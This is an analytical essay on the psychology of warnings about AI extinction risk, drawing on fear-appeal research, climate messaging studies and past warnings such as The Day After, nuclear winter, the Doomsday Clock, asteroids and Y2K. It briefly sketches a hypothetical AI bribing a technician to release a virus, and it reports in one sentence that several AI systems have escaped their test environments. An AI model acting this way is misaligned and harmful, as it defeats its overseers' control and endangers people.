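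Personal motives could affect how people judge warnings about AI. Someone who dislikes regulation may look harder for flaws in warnings that seem to call for it, and an executive whose fortune depends on AI has an obvious reason to find those warnings weak. This is conjecture, and motives can also favor the warnings, since a researcher paid by a safety charity has a reason to find them strong. In either case, the motive is a reason to check the person's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

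People may also keep quiet about a danger so as not to look foolish. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. The second group had only ten students, but the difference is very large. Embarrassment may not fully explain this, because other people's calm is also some evidence that nothing is wrong.

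An official who privately worries about AI extinction could be in a similar position at a meeting where nobody mentions it. Each person might take the others' silence as a sign that the idea is silly. Films about AI catastrophe may add to the embarrassment, since a serious warning can sound like the plot of *The Terminator*. These effects are plausible, but the smoke experiment cannot show how often they occur in government. It does suggest a simple precaution, which is to have officials write down their views separately before discussing them.

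### What makes people too afraid

People can also be more frightened than the evidence justifies. In a 1987 article, Slovic reported how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th, well below X-rays. Slovic found that people fear a hazard more when it inspires dread, meaning it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and able to kill many people at once. They also tend to fear hazards that are new, invisible and poorly understood.

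AI extinction has nearly all of these qualities, so people might fear it more than they should even if the chance were tiny. But dread is partly reasonable, because the public also considered the worst possible accident, while the experts' rankings closely followed deaths in a typical year. A risk that has killed nobody so far but might kill everyone would look negligible on the experts' measure.

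Dread can do a lot of harm. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that the switch to driving caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Fear of AI could do similar harm if it led hospitals to reject a life-saving diagnostic tool that has nothing to do with the systems that might escape control.

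Worry can also affect people's decisions more than probability does. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes an experiment on insurance against large but very unlikely losses. Many people would pay nothing, but many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the chances were vague, as they are for AI, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Their worry predicted what they would pay much better than their estimate of the chance did, and a thousandfold increase in the chance had almost no effect. This resembles the probability neglect that Sunstein describes. Someone who neglects probability in this way would be about as alarmed by a p(doom) of 0.01% as by one of 10%.

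A vivid story can make an event seem more likely even when its details make the event less likely. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the following year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2%. Other participants estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. The California disaster cannot be more likely, because it is only one way such a flood could happen.

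A story in which an AI system bribes a laboratory technician, obtains a virus and releases it in twelve airports is easier to believe than the bare statement that AI might kill everyone, even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely. This is a problem for governments because serious models need detailed scenarios. Analysts can reduce it by giving the probability of a whole class of events before describing one example.

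The 5% and 15% medians may be too high. People who received Coleman and colleagues' training gave much lower estimates than people who did not, perhaps because first guesses exaggerate the chance and a little thought corrects them. Or the trainees may have imitated the low probabilities in the exercises. The mean in the first American survey was even higher, at 20%, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up.

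Other people can increase fear as well as suppress it. If calm neighbours can persuade someone to ignore smoke, frightened ones can presumably lead them to mistake steam for smoke. Carlsmith worried that his own circle might be affecting his judgement in this way. People could be embarrassed to give a low estimate in a community that admires taking the danger seriously, just as they can be embarrassed to give a high one in a sceptical office. That too is conjecture, but anyone who dismisses scepticism as a product of social pressure should apply the same explanation to alarm.

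### When dismissal is reasonable

Nobody has time to investigate every warning. Kunreuther and Pauly argue in *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) that sensible people may fail to insure against rare disasters because finding out how likely they are takes effort. The same reasoning applies to a voter who would need weeks of reading to form a view on AI extinction risk and could do little with the answer. This reasoning does not excuse a government, which can pay a few analysts to do the reading for millions of people.

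Failed prophecies are another reason people doubt doomsday scenarios. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by 22 October 1844, and some gave up their farms and businesses. The radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Every prediction of the end of the world whose date has passed has been wrong, so it is reasonable to ignore a new one supported only by the prophet's confidence.

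The failure of past doomsday prophecies is some evidence that the prophets know nothing, even though, as people usually reply, no observer survives to record a true prophecy. Imagine 1,000 planets that each hear ten prophecies of doom. On 500 of them, the prophecies are baseless. On the other 500, each prophecy has a 10% chance of coming true, so only about 174 planets survive all ten. Every surviving planet has seen ten prophecies fail, but on about 74% of them the prophecies were baseless. Survivors who initially thought the two kinds of planet equally likely should now lean towards thinking that their prophets know nothing.

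Some philosophers object that humanity's survival cannot count as evidence, because people could never have observed their own extinction. Another philosopher, John Leslie, answered with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death either, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Leslie's answer is persuasive, and it means that humanity's survival is some evidence against prophets' claims that doom was likely.

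Failed doomsday predictions are weak evidence about AI risk. William Miller used the Bible to calculate that Christ would return by 1844, and his failure shows that this was a bad method. People who warn about AI rely on arguments about machines that did not exist then, and those arguments may be wrong for different reasons. Humanity's survival until now is also weak evidence about a technology that nobody has yet built.

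It is fairer to judge forecasters by their predictions of smaller disasters, because people would survive to check them. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. No famine on that scale occurred, which counts fully against his method, because survivors would have reported one. AI forecasters can be judged the same way. Several AI systems have now broken out of their test environments, which is some reason to trust researchers who predicted this years ago more. A researcher who predicted mass deaths by 2025 is somewhat less credible because the prediction failed.

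## Fear, hope and the belief that action can help

People who accept that a danger is real may still turn away from it if they see nothing they can do. A fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, therefore usually also tells people how to protect themselves. This advice gives people what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that an action would reduce the threat and that they can take it. The 2023 statement on AI extinction named nothing that an ordinary reader could do.

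### How people respond to a threat

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements that people make, one after the other.

People who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the warning, even if the remedy is easy. In 1988 American officials urged about 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

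If the threat seems serious, people go on to judge their efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could manage it. If the message doesn't cover this, they fall back on experience and existing beliefs. People who feel able to deal with the threat try to control the danger. Others try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the message as manipulation. More fear produces more action until the threat begins to outweigh efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point, and more denial after that.

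Suppose a woman who often burns in the sun reads a leaflet that says, "Skin cancer kills, and people who burn as often as you do are at high risk." She believes it. The leaflet does not mention prevention, so she thinks of her twenty summers of sunburn and concludes that it is too late for her. She tells herself that doctors exaggerate and throws the leaflet away, which she would have done sooner if it had been more alarming.

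A second version of the leaflet adds, "Sunscreen lowers your risk at any age, and it takes a minute to put on." She is just as frightened, but now she knows of a remedy that works and that she can manage, so she buys a bottle. The model predicts denial after the first version and action after the second, even though both describe the same threat.

### What experiments on fear appeals found

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect. The average person who saw the frightening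 message was closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

Fear appeals with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one, so Witte was right that efficacy matters. Witte's model also predicts that fear appeals backfire when people feel helpless, but the appeals without an efficacy statement still worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm on average.

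This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because leaving out an efficacy statement does not make people feel helpless. Most smokers, for example, already know they would be safer if they stopped. The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. A few small experiments in the collection do show the predicted reversal. In one about bulimia, a frightening message changed behaviour by 1.40 standard deviations in the intended direction when efficacy was high, and by 0.60 in the wrong direction when it was low, though each comparison involved only 22 people.

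In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, strongly frightening messages were no more effective than moderately frightening ones. A writer who has already told readers that everyone might die probably gains little by describing how that could happen.

How far these results apply to AI is less clear. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, where one person's action can make a large difference to that person. Only 13 concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.45. In a small 1965 study, frightening people about a threat to their families changed their attitudes a good deal (0.84), but frightening them about a threat to the nation did not (0.01). This fits the idea that people respond less to shared dangers. However, the groups had fewer than 30 people, and frightening listeners about a threat to themselves had the opposite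 of the intended effect, so the whole pattern may be chance.

Researchers also measure attitudes and intentions more often than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies recorded whether people were vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in vaccination rates.

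### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI than skin cancer is, because no individual can prevent it. *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of the images used to represent climate change. Frightening images attracted attention but generally failed to make people feel personally engaged, and unthreatening images connected with everyday concerns did better. However, *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic* (Reynolds, 2020) describes an experiment by Brandi Morris and colleagues that suggested people engage more with a climate appeal that has a pessimistic ending than with one that has a hopeful ending.

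A much larger experiment indicates that both sides may have been right about different things. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, to test effort, the researchers asked participants to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

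Willingness to share was a poor measure of the gloomy message's overall effect. The message raised it by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but people who read the message finished fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group did. The message also lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was weak or moderate.

The reason effort fell is uncertain. People may have thought planting a few trees was pointless after reading about an overwhelming danger, an explanation close to Witte's. They may also have run out of patience, because the tree-planting task came at the end and the interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues allowed for the time each intervention took, five of the 11 increased tree planting, though the gloomy message was not among them. Half of all participants finished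 all eight pages, which also limited the room for improvement.

None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting before that adjustment, and the largest gains were only 2.3 points out of 100 in belief and 2.6 in policy support. In a linked study, behavioural scientists tried to predict the results for Americans, but their forecasts for tree planting were no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a reason to distrust anyone, expert or not, who is sure how the public will react to a warning about AI.

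### Newer results on fear and hope

Later studies weaken the case against gloomy messages. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), which also measured willingness to exert effort for the climate, found some evidence in favour of "doom and gloom" messages. It found more consistent evidence for two other approaches, one of which made climate change feel closer to people's own lives. The fall in tree planting may therefore be partly due to the design of the 63-country experiment.

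Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults. Intentions to act rose most when people imagined themselves living in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise made them more afraid and angrier, but no more convinced that their actions would have an impact. Teaching people how much various actions cut emissions strengthened their belief in the impact of those actions, but did not make them more willing to take them.

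This is some evidence against the view that every warning needs to convince people that action can help. However, the imagined future was preventable, so the exercise hinted that action could help, even though participants' ratings did not show it. Sinclair and colleagues also measured intentions, and the tree-planting result shows that effort can move in the opposite direction.

The kind of fear may matter too. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 418 British participants in the 63-country project. People who felt more fearful supported climate policies more, people who felt more dread supported them less, and neither feeling predicted tree planting. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread is fear so intense that it saps motivation, which would fit Witte's critical point. The evidence is thin, partly because they asked how people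 felt in general, and only after the other questions. They also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and 30 such tests would produce one or two apparent findings by chance. Fear and dread are also so alike that their effects may be hard to separate statistically.

Messages can combine hope and fear. In both large experiments, one of the best interventions asked people to write a letter about what they were doing to protect the climate, for a child they were close to to read in the future. In the 63-country study, it increased policy support more than any other intervention. In the American study, it had the second-largest effect on intentions to act, and it raised hope, determination and anger together. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (2026), a review of messages about climate and health, concludes that describing a threat and then a remedy may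 make people hopeful, but finds little evidence that this works better than other approaches.

### Why efficacy has to be political

Individuals cannot protect themselves from AI extinction through their own precautions. If a person stops using chatbots, the risk to them and their family stays almost exactly the same. Only actions that change what governments or AI companies do could matter, so a message has to persuade people that a political request would work.

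| Danger | What one person can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Wear sunscreen | Nobody |
| Climate change | Fly less, or vote for a carbon tax | Millions of other people, companies and governments |
| AI extinction | Ask a legislator to support inspections of AI companies | Other voters, the legislature, AI companies and perhaps other countries |

Each additional group that must act gives people another reason to doubt that an effort will succeed. Suppose a voter is sure she can write a letter. She thinks there is a 50% chance that enough others will write too, a 20% chance that the government will then act, and a 30% chance that its measures will prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. She would give the effort a 3% chance of succeeding, even before considering how little her own letter adds. Telling her that writing takes only two minutes addresses only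 her ability to write, which she never doubted. She would learn more from an example of a legislator who changed position after receiving such letters.

Climate research gives some grounds for optimism about asking people to take political action. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans to see which would increase public, political and financial advocacy. The most consistently effective intervention stressed what people can achieve together and how good taking part feels. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and was the best intervention among Democrats. Appeals to values such as purity and sanctity had positive effects even among Republicans.

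Longer programmes have changed what people say they do day to day. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* (2025), people who received moral arguments through an app recorded civic and political climate actions at a 34% higher rate than the control group. These actions included looking up information, talking to friends and joining campaigns. The treated group recorded at least one on 18 of the 56 days, against 16 for the control group. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) report in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* that a six-week course increased advocacy, activism and civic participation among students in the Netherlands. But only 31 students took the course, and few members of the public would commit to six weeks of lessons on AI.

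Offering people an easier action can make them less committed to a harder one. *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors* (2025) found that participants became less committed to collective action, such as voting and protesting, when they were taught which changes in their own lives would cut emissions most. The researchers gave participants no figures for what collective action achieves, and they think such figures might have prevented the decline. An AI campaign that asked supporters to boycott a chatbot might similarly make them less likely to write to legislators.

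Witte's model also needs adjusting for dangers that individuals cannot reduce on their own. She counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor, like denial, as a way of controlling fear. But the neighbours cannot make the reactor safer themselves, and protest may be their most effective way of getting someone else to do it. Anger about AI could be a sign that a warning has worked if the angry person goes on to demand something specific, and that it has failed otherwise.

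Governments can also help people believe that action can help. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations in which only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. A minister who warned of losing control of AI could expect similar questions, and would need a plan in order to answer them.

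### What would show that a political request works

Doctors who recommend sunscreen can cite evidence that it prevents cancer, but campaigners have no comparable evidence that letters to legislators will reduce extinction risk. It would be dishonest to invent a claim that the letters work. Two kinds of experiment could provide some of the missing evidence.

The first would test whether people act. Researchers would randomly assign readers to receive a warning about AI, a request to write to their legislator, both, or neither. They would then count the letters that arrived over the following months instead of asking people what they intended to do. If 1% of readers wrote after the warning alone, 1% after the request alone and 4% after both, the combination would have an effect that neither part has alone. If both together produced fewer letters than the request alone, fear would be discouraging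 people from writing.

The second would test whether legislators respond, which counting letters cannot show. Britain's House of Commons has 650 members, so a campaign could run in 325 constituencies chosen at random. Suppose 10% of members would sign a motion on AI safety without any campaign. If the letters raised that to 20%, about 65 members would sign in the campaign's constituencies and about 33 elsewhere, too large a difference to attribute to chance. If the letters raised it only to 12%, the difference would be about six members, which could easily be chance. Members also talk to one another, so some in the other constituencies might sign because a colleague had received letters, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was.

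Legislators can sign a motion with little effort or political risk. Votes on a bill would be better evidence, but they are rarer and tend to follow party lines, so an experiment of this size might detect only a very large effect on them.

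## How warnings of nuclear war, asteroids and the year 2000 computer fault were received

Film-makers, scientists and engineers have warned the public about other disasters that had never happened, and the effects of several of these warnings can be checked. The warnings were not controlled experiments, so causes are harder to separate than in the climate studies. But they reached far more people than the studies did, and they concerned real decisions, such as whether to build missiles or pay for a telescope.

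### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about people in and around Kansas City during a nuclear war. Many of the survivors sicken from radiation, and squatters kill a farmer on his own land. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, then a record for a television film. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), David Craig, a television producer who wrote a book about the film, says a drama could reach more people than news programmes about the arms race did.

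Supporters and opponents both expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties to recruit members. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or nuclear weapons. The researchers also checked how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear weapons freeze stayed the same, and hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

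*The Day After* had little room to increase support for a nuclear weapons freeze. Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans already supported one in 1982, while about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. The film did nothing to settle that doubt. Its makers had cut a reference to American missiles in Europe, and ABC refused to run an antinuclear group's advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. In Witte's terms, viewers saw a fear appeal with no efficacy statement, meaning that it showed them a threat without telling them what they could do about it.

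Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in how salient nuclear war was to people and how they felt about it. People felt less able to help prevent a war and had less desire to survive one, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Witte's model would not predict that combination. However, Crossen and colleagues' records suggest that few people acted on these intentions.

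Many of the changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible but means they had no unaffected group for comparison. Other news may have contributed. On 23 November, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe.

Over a longer period, nuclear war did rise in the ranking of national problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* reports that 17% of people named it as the country's chief concern in 1982 and 26% in early 1985. In the same polls, the share naming unemployment fell from 46% to 24%. When fewer people name unemployment, more must name something else, so the film may have had little to do with the rise.

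### The evidence on President Reagan

Even if the film *The Day After* failed to move its 100 million viewers, it could still influence nuclear policy by moving the president. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, Ronald Reagan wrote that an advance copy had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

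The diary supports only part of this. In the same entry, Reagan reacted to the film by writing that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In a second *Diary Entry* (1983), two days before the broadcast, he called the film "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and planned to "take it over" as an argument for what his government was already doing. That day he also discussed opening new channels to the Soviet leaders, who he thought were genuinely afraid of attack, and attended a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war.

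Reagan's tone towards Moscow softened in a speech in January 1984. The film was one of several possible causes, and the briefing is at least as plausible. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with the missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. The treaty that removed those missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The film probably deepened a fear that Reagan already had, but nobody can show that he would have acted differently without it.

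Reagan's staff handled the film skilfully. In *The Day After*, a White House memo written before the broadcast, Hopkins (1983) expected the film to affect public opinion significantly and recommended ways to limit the damage or turn the film to the government's advantage. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz said on ABC that the purpose of American policy was to prevent nuclear war. Crossen and colleagues found that the one surprising change in opinion was a rally that helped Reagan. Shultz's appearance may explain some of the rally, since people who frighten the public about a danger cannot control which remedy the public will think of.

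### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the film, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of the Sunday magazine *Parade* that a nuclear war could also freeze the survivors. The idea came partly from a 1971 dust storm on Mars, which had warmed the planet's upper air and cooled its surface. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how Sagan and four colleagues applied the same physics to the Earth. Smoke from burning cities and forests would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground below dark and cold. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and the surface cooled to −25°C, cold enough to kill crops and farm animals.

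Sagan's team hired a public relations firm and held a conference in Washington the day after the article appeared. The journal *Science* did not publish the paper until December. Powell says Sagan avoided the normal channels of scientific review. That is a little harsh, since scientists had discussed the work at a private meeting in April, but the public did hear the conclusion before most scientists could examine the calculation.

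The article included a box headed "Something you can do", which asked readers to write to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out that two letters are a small response to the worst catastrophe in history. Sagan did at least suggest something people could do, which the film did not.

Public fear did not rise with the publicity. Powell finds that Americans' expectations of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time the article and the film appeared. Anyone who hopes to mobilise people may also need to distinguish two kinds of fear.

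Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analyzed surveys of American high-school seniors in a 1986 study that Powell discusses. They found that students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics than other students, while those who believed humanity would not survive were less interested.

Later studies predicted a less severe nuclear winter. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to supply heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call "nuclear autumn". Sagan's team also reduced its estimates in 1990. In 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt harvests across South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough to do this, and he later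 listed the forecast among his mistakes.

Since 2007, several groups using modern climate models have again found that smoke from a large nuclear war could cool the Earth for years and cause mass starvation. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have argued that much less smoke would rise high enough to have this effect. The dispute is now mostly about how cities would burn.

The damage to Sagan's credibility is hard to measure. In a column for the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), George Weigel called nuclear winter a "scare perpetrated by Carl Sagan" and an example of politicised science. But Weigel had called *The Day After* "nuclear pornography" before it was broadcast, so the revisions can't have turned him against such warnings, though they did give him a better argument. Had Sagan published a range of temperatures that included the milder outcomes, the later results would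 have looked like progress rather than a retreat from his claims.

Governments drew different lessons from the theory of nuclear winter. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, much as Reagan had said of the film. Gorbachev said years later that the research had been a great stimulus for him to act, though his own recollection is weak evidence of his motives.

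### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by veterans of the atomic bomb project, has used its Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close humanity is to "midnight", or destroying itself. In January 2026 the magazine moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. The magazine's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) cites nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI, and blames leaders for letting international cooperation collapse.

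No formula determines the Doomsday Clock's time. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Bulletin's editor moved the hand until his death in 1973, and a board of experts has done so since. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Bulletin's then president calls the setting "a judgment by experts".

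Critics say the Clock therefore measures nothing. Mediaite's *Stop Taking the 'Doomsday Clock' Seriously* notes that the Clock stood at seven minutes during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, probably the most dangerous days of the Cold War, and moved back to twelve minutes the next year. The magazine that publishes the Clock replied, in a Q&A reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), that too little was known during the crisis to justify a move, and that afterwards the two sides installed a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. It adds that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compares the board that sets it to a doctor making a diagnosis.

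The reply explains 1962 but does not answer the main objection, which is that the clock's setting can't be tested. A doctor's diagnosis can turn out to be wrong, but if the board had chosen 100 seconds in 2026 instead of 85, nothing that happened afterwards could show which setting was better. The single hand also represents several dangers, so readers can't tell how much of the latest move is due to AI. And the hand has little room left to move closer to midnight. It has moved eight times since 2010, always towards midnight, and in 2025 the board moved it by one second and asked people to treat that as a sign of extreme danger.

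The Doomsday Clock is good at getting attention. Even The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, which scorns the Clock's science, calls it an "amazingly successful public relations stunt". It is less clear whether the attention leads to anything. The New Statesman (2023) argued that such catastrophic messages may hinder action because people need hope as well as fear. The climate experiments give that claim only mixed support, and nobody has tested it on the Clock. Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) makes a better criticism, that the Clock undermines its publisher's own aim of putting events into context.

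### Asteroids

In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide might hit the Earth in 2028. Within about a day, other astronomers had recalculated its orbit, partly from old photographs, and ruled out a collision. The embarrassment encouraged astronomers to check one another's calculations before going public.

The next year, astronomers adopted the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised. It scores an object from 0 to 10 by combining its chance of hitting the Earth with the energy of the impact. A score of 0 means the hazard is negligible, and 10 means a certain collision that could end civilisation. Unlike the Doomsday Clock, the scale has published rules, so two astronomers with the same data will reach the same score.

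The original wording of the Torino scale, which rates asteroid impact hazards, caused needless alarm. It described level 1 as "meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", although nearly every object at those levels turns out to be harmless. In 2005 astronomers changed level 1 to "normal" and levels 2 to 4 to "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording makes it clear that the public usually doesn't need to act at these levels.

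Congress pressed NASA to search for near-Earth asteroids and funded the work. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of those at least a kilometre across, and it reached that goal by about 2011. None of the asteroids it has found of that size is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. A 2005 law told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found less than half by 2025, so even a popular, measurable goal did not guarantee enough funding.

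The best test of the system was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could have devastated a city. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by late January they put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 above 1%, which made it a 3 on the Torino scale. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to a few thousandths of 1% in less than a week.

The estimated odds of an asteroid impact often rise before they vanish, though to someone following the news this looked like a scare that collapsed. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line. Better observations shorten the line, and while the Earth is still on it, the Earth covers a larger share and the odds rise. Once the line no longer includes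 the Earth, the odds fall to zero.

| Length of the line | Is the Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300,000 km | Yes | 1% |
| 650,000 km | Yes | 2% |
| 430,000 km | Yes | 3% |
| 100,000 km | No | 0% |

If each night's observations remove a tenth of the line of positions the asteroid could occupy, there is roughly a 90% chance that the Earth is on the part that remains, in which case the odds of impact rise slightly, and a 10% chance that it is on the part removed, in which case they drop to zero. Small rises are therefore common, and the fall is sudden. A rise from 1% to 3% is still evidence of greater danger, but even at 3%, the odds will end at zero 97 times in 100.

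The European Space Agency had told the public this in January, before the odds peaked. When the odds fell, the agency appeared to have predicted it, so the warning did not look like a mistake. An AI researcher who raises a p(doom) from 1% to 3% can't offer the same explanation, because no observation due next month will settle the question.

### The year 2000 fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1999 became 99. On 1 January 2000, a computer might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a debt, reject a valid card or stop working. The consultant Peter de Jager warned of this in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". By the late 1990s some commentators were predicting power cuts, and the economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70%.

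Warnings about the year 2000 computer fault led to repairs worldwide, with estimates of the total cost ranging from about $300 billion to $600 billion, including around $100 billion in the United States. Little went wrong when the date arrived. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

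People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the threat was exaggerated. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin note that even those who had done little to prepare, including small businesses and countries such as Italy and Russia, had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone. They also point to faults that engineers found in testing, and to payment cards that shops rejected in the 1990s because they expired in 2000.

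Both sides can be partly right, because the value of a repair depended on the system. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, checking each costs $1,000, and 20 would fail. Checking them all costs $1 million. If each failure costs $10,000 to fix afterwards, waiting is better because it costs only $200,000. If each failure costs $1 million, waiting costs $20 million. Banks and power companies were probably right to check nearly everything, while many offices could have waited for something to break.

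The quiet start to 2000 is weak evidence of whether the warnings were justified, because successful repairs and a false alarm would both have produced it. The only good way to tell the two apart is to compare places that prepared with places that did not. That comparison supports the sceptics' view that the threat was exaggerated, but it does not show that the faults were imaginary.

### Comparing the warnings

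The cases differ in whether people had seen anything like the danger before, whether measurements could confirm it or rule it out, whether there was a specific remedy, and who gave the warning.

| Warning | Seen anything like it? | Could measurement settle it? | Specific remedy? | Who spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Yes, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | Not in the film | A television network |
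| Nuclear winter | Only volcanoes and dust storms | In part | Fewer weapons | Scientists who opposed the arms race |
| Doomsday Clock | Depends on the danger | No | Dozens over the years | A magazine's board of experts |
| Asteroids | Only small impacts | Yes, often within weeks | Telescopes, then deflection | Astronomers and space agencies |
| Year 2000 fault | Yes, minor date errors | Yes, by testing | Repair the software | Engineers, consultants and governments |
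| AI extinction | No | Not yet | People disagree | AI researchers and companies |

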